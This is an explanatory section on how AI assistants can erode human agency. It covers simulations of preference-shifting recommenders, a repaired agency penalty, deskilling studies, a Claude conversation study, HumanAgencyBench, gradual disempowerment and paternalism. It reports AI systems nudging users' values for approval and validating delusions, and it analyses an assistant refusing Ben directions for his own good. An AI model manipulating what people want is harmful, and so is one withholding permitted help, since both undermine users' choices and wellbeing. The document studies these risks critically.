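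### Losing options to a helpful system

In the cases so far, people adapted after a loss. AI could also first change what people want, and remove their options as a result. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this can happen even if an AI is truthful, seeks no power and does exactly what people intend. They define agency as the future availability of options that contribute to a person's well-being, and note that this is close to capability.

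The argument starts from the fact that an AI trained to win people's approval can succeed either by serving their goals better or by making those goals simpler and more predictable, and so easier to serve. Users are unlikely to object, because they can lose control and still feel that they have it. An AI that relies on people to reject harmful suggestions therefore relies on them to notice that their own judgement has changed.

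Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with three simulations. In the first, a simulated person chooses at random among four actions:

| Action | Chance of a reward | Size of the reward | Share of the time the AI rated it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 28% |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 31% |
| 4 | 1% | 100 | 18% |

All four actions are worth 1 on average, so the person has no reason to prefer one. An AI observes 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate of each action's value, moving it a tenth of the way towards each new reward. One lucky result can therefore make a risky action's estimate the highest for a while. The last column, an average over ten runs, shows that the AI rates some actions above others even though the person has no preference. The AI does not yet influence the person.

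In the second simulation, random outside influences push the value of each action up or down. After 10,000 steps, the person still chooses all four actions about equally often. The third simulation adds an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation slightly raises that action's value. This effect is only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but the person ends up choosing one action almost every time.

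Such a weak nudge can matter because repeated nudges add up, while random influences mostly cancel out. If each random push moved an action's value by 1 in either direction, 10,000 of them would typically leave it about 100 from where it began. The same number of nudges of 0.005 towards that action would raise its value by 50. Feedback then strengthens the effect, because the AI keeps recommending the action it has already made more attractive.

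The person also collected much more reward with the AI than without it. A designer who measured only satisfaction would wrongly call this a success. As Perrier (2026) explains in *Post-AGI Economies*, satisfying a wish that someone else induced is worth less to a person than satisfying one they formed themselves.

These simulations show what follows if recommendations change people's values, but not how strongly real recommendations change them. The simulated person never gets bored, seeks variety or resents being steered. Because all four actions were equally good to begin with, it isn't obvious how much the person has lost by settling on one. The loss would be serious if circumstances changed and that action stopped being rewarding.

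### A penalty on lost agency

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that an AI needs a separate term for agency in its objective, alongside the approval it expects from people. Let fᵢ be the value of a person's goal i before an action, counting both how much the goal would add to their well-being and how able they are to achieve it. Let fᵢ′ be its value afterwards. The agency term is

K = Σ Uᵢ · fᵢ′

where Uᵢ is 1 if the goal has kept or gained value, and some other number, ζᵢ, if it has lost value. With several people, the sum runs over everyone's goals. The purpose of ζ is to stop big gains in some goals from justifying the complete loss of others.

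As written, the formula doesn't do this. Suppose someone has two goals worth 5 each, so that K is 10 if the AI does nothing. An action raises the first to 20 and destroys the second, reducing its value to 0. Multiplying 0 by ζ still gives 0, so K is 20 whatever ζ is, and the AI destroys the goal. A negative ζ makes matters worse. With ζ = −3, an action that left the second goal with a value of 1 would score 17, while one that destroyed it would score 20.

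The repair is simple. The penalty should depend on how much value a goal has lost, not on how much is left:

K = Σ (fᵢ′ − κ · max(fᵢ − fᵢ′, 0))

Destroying the second goal then gives 20 − 5κ, which is below 10 for any κ above 2. This version resembles the loss-only penalties described earlier, but a large enough gain could still outweigh the loss.

In their simulation, Mitelut and colleagues replaced their penalty with a hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any action. The person's choices stayed more varied, a result they call trivial. It still suggests a practical rule of limiting an AI's influence on what people want without trying to calculate how much each shift harms them. The researchers also concede that nobody could compute the effects of every action on everyone's future agency. As a starting point, they propose checking actions against another published list, the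 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### Measured effects on skills

There is better evidence about skills than about wishes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel but still did some examinations without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after.

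Like a starting-state baseline, this comparison counts everything that changed between the two periods as an effect of the AI, but the patients or the doctors' workload may also have differed. The study is a serious warning because the doctors were experienced and missed growths can kill. However, it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, and it can't show whether the skill would return with practice.

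Randomized experiments come closer to an inaction baseline, because the control group shows what would have happened without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assisted group averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. The assisted group was slightly faster at the task, but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

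In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in the practice sessions than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. They did not think they had learned less. A second group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They scored 127% higher in practice than students without AI, and about the same in the exam.

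The last two experiments measured people's failure to gain skills rather than the loss of skills they already had. They also covered single tasks over hours or weeks, with assistants weaker than today's. But together they are strong evidence that some ways of using AI leave people less able to manage without it, and they show that the assistant's design matters a great deal.

An impact penalty could easily miss this. Suppose Ben's assistant finds step-free routes for him, and after a year he can find only the route to the library on his own. He still has all five options with the assistant, so his empowerment is unchanged at 2.32 bits, but without it he has only two options, or 1 bit. The penalty has to measure what he could do with the assistant switched off, as the exams in these experiments did.

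Averaging over the chance of a breakdown would not be enough. Without the assistant, Ben would get what he wanted half the time, given his usual mix of days. If it fails on one day in a hundred, his expected loss is only 0.005 a day, which almost any task reward would outweigh. But if the company shuts the service down, he loses 0.5 every day, and so does everyone else who has come to depend on it in the same way.

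### Disempowerment in conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study that warned about training assistants for short-term satisfaction, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. An automated system rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions. Severe potential was rare:

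| What the conversation could distort | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Examples included an assistant confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, passing firm moral judgement on a user's partner, and writing personal messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and they rose over the period studied, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

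Users rated these conversations higher than others, as Elster's and Sen's arguments suggest they would, which supports the warning about short-term satisfaction. The study measured only potential effects, since the researchers saw just the conversations and mostly could not tell whether anybody's life had changed. Severe cases were rare, but at a rate of one in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 77,000 of them daily.

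*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. Language models write the test messages and grade the replies. Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, so a single average would have hidden their main weakness. The benchmark measures what assistants write, not how it affects users, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

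### The forecast of gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the much larger claim that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people adopt them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

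Kulveit and colleagues argue that the votes and money people could use to stop this would also lose power. Wages would fall as a share of income, and AI would shape more of the culture in which voters form their opinions. A company or country that kept people in charge might also lose out to rivals that didn't. The economy, culture and the state would put pressure on one another. For example, companies with fewer workers could lobby a state that depended less on workers' taxes.

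This is a forecast, and the studies above don't confirm it, since doctors finding fewer growths isn't evidence that people will lose political influence. The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role, and on people failing to coordinate while they still have the power to. Critics can point out that an AI that faithfully served its users would warn them of the danger and help them resist. That helps only if the users can act together, since one firm keeping its staff doesn't stop its competitors from replacing theirs. The mechanism is still plausible, and states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent.

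No impact penalty on a single AI would prevent gradual disempowerment. If one company's AI didn't take over a job, another's would, so neither AI causes a loss relative to the inaction baseline. This is the same problem as the two robots on the ramp, but with thousands of AIs. Only rules that apply to all of them at once could help, and governments would have to make those rules.

### When the person chooses the loss

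Sometimes people want to give up a skill. Most drivers who rely on satellite navigation are glad to have stopped reading maps. People can usually keep a capability without using it, as someone who fasts keeps the ability to eat, but skills fade without use. If Ben chooses every day not to find his own way, he will eventually lose the ability to do so. London and Heidari count skills among the personal characteristics that people build up through practice, but their conditions apply at a single moment and would not detect this slow decline.

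Protecting the skill could therefore mean making Ben use it, which is paternalism: interfering with someone's choice for their own good. London and Heidari discuss a case adapted from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them wants to go uptown. Distracted by the conversation, she steps onto a downtown train. Her friend pulls her off by the hand, and she is annoyed until she learns why. London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four conditions, which the table also applies to an assistant that refuses to give Ben a route:

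| Condition | The friend on the platform | The assistant that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The helper knows what the person would choose on reflection | Yes, she wants to go uptown | Doubtful, since Ben may prefer to save his energy for his book |
| The person is unaware of a fact that would change their choice | Yes, it is the wrong train | Perhaps, if he doesn't know that the skill is fading |
| There is no way to tell them so that they can choose | Yes, the train is about to leave | No, there are months in which to tell him |
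| The interference does not cost them more than the mistake would | Yes, it is only a tug on the hand | Not if it leaves him stranded in the rain |

The third condition decides most such cases. Unlike a train that leaves in seconds, a skill fades over months, so an assistant nearly always has time to explain and let the person decide. It could tell Ben that he hasn't planned a route himself since March and offer hints instead of directions, as the mathematics tutor did. If he still wants directions, it should give them. London and Heidari expect justified paternalism to be rare because helpers often misjudge what other people value. One of their examples of unjustified paternalism is installing a monitoring system for an older relative's safety when the relative cares more about privacy.

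People can also ask for limits in advance. London and Heidari describe software that stops its owner from sending messages while drunk, and tools that block phone scams. Ben could similarly set himself a narrow, temporary limit by telling his assistant to make him find his own way every Friday and to ignore his complaints that day.

One drawback of leaving the choice to the person, raised in the Pomona College notes, is that people whose wishes have adapted will choose according to those wishes. The problem is worse if the assistant produced those wishes. If an assistant has spent a year making itself indispensable, Ben's wish to keep relying on it isn't good evidence that he is better off. The test from *What are Adaptive Preferences?* helps here. A driver who could once read maps well knows what she is giving up, but a new programmer who has never found a bug without AI doesn't. There is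 therefore a stronger case for giving beginners hints first, provided that they can still ask for the answer.

The four conditions don't apply when a person's loss of skill would harm others, because the interference is then no longer for that person's own good. For example, a patient could be harmed if a doctor can't find a growth when the software is down, so a hospital can require its doctors to do some examinations unaided, even if all of them would rather not.
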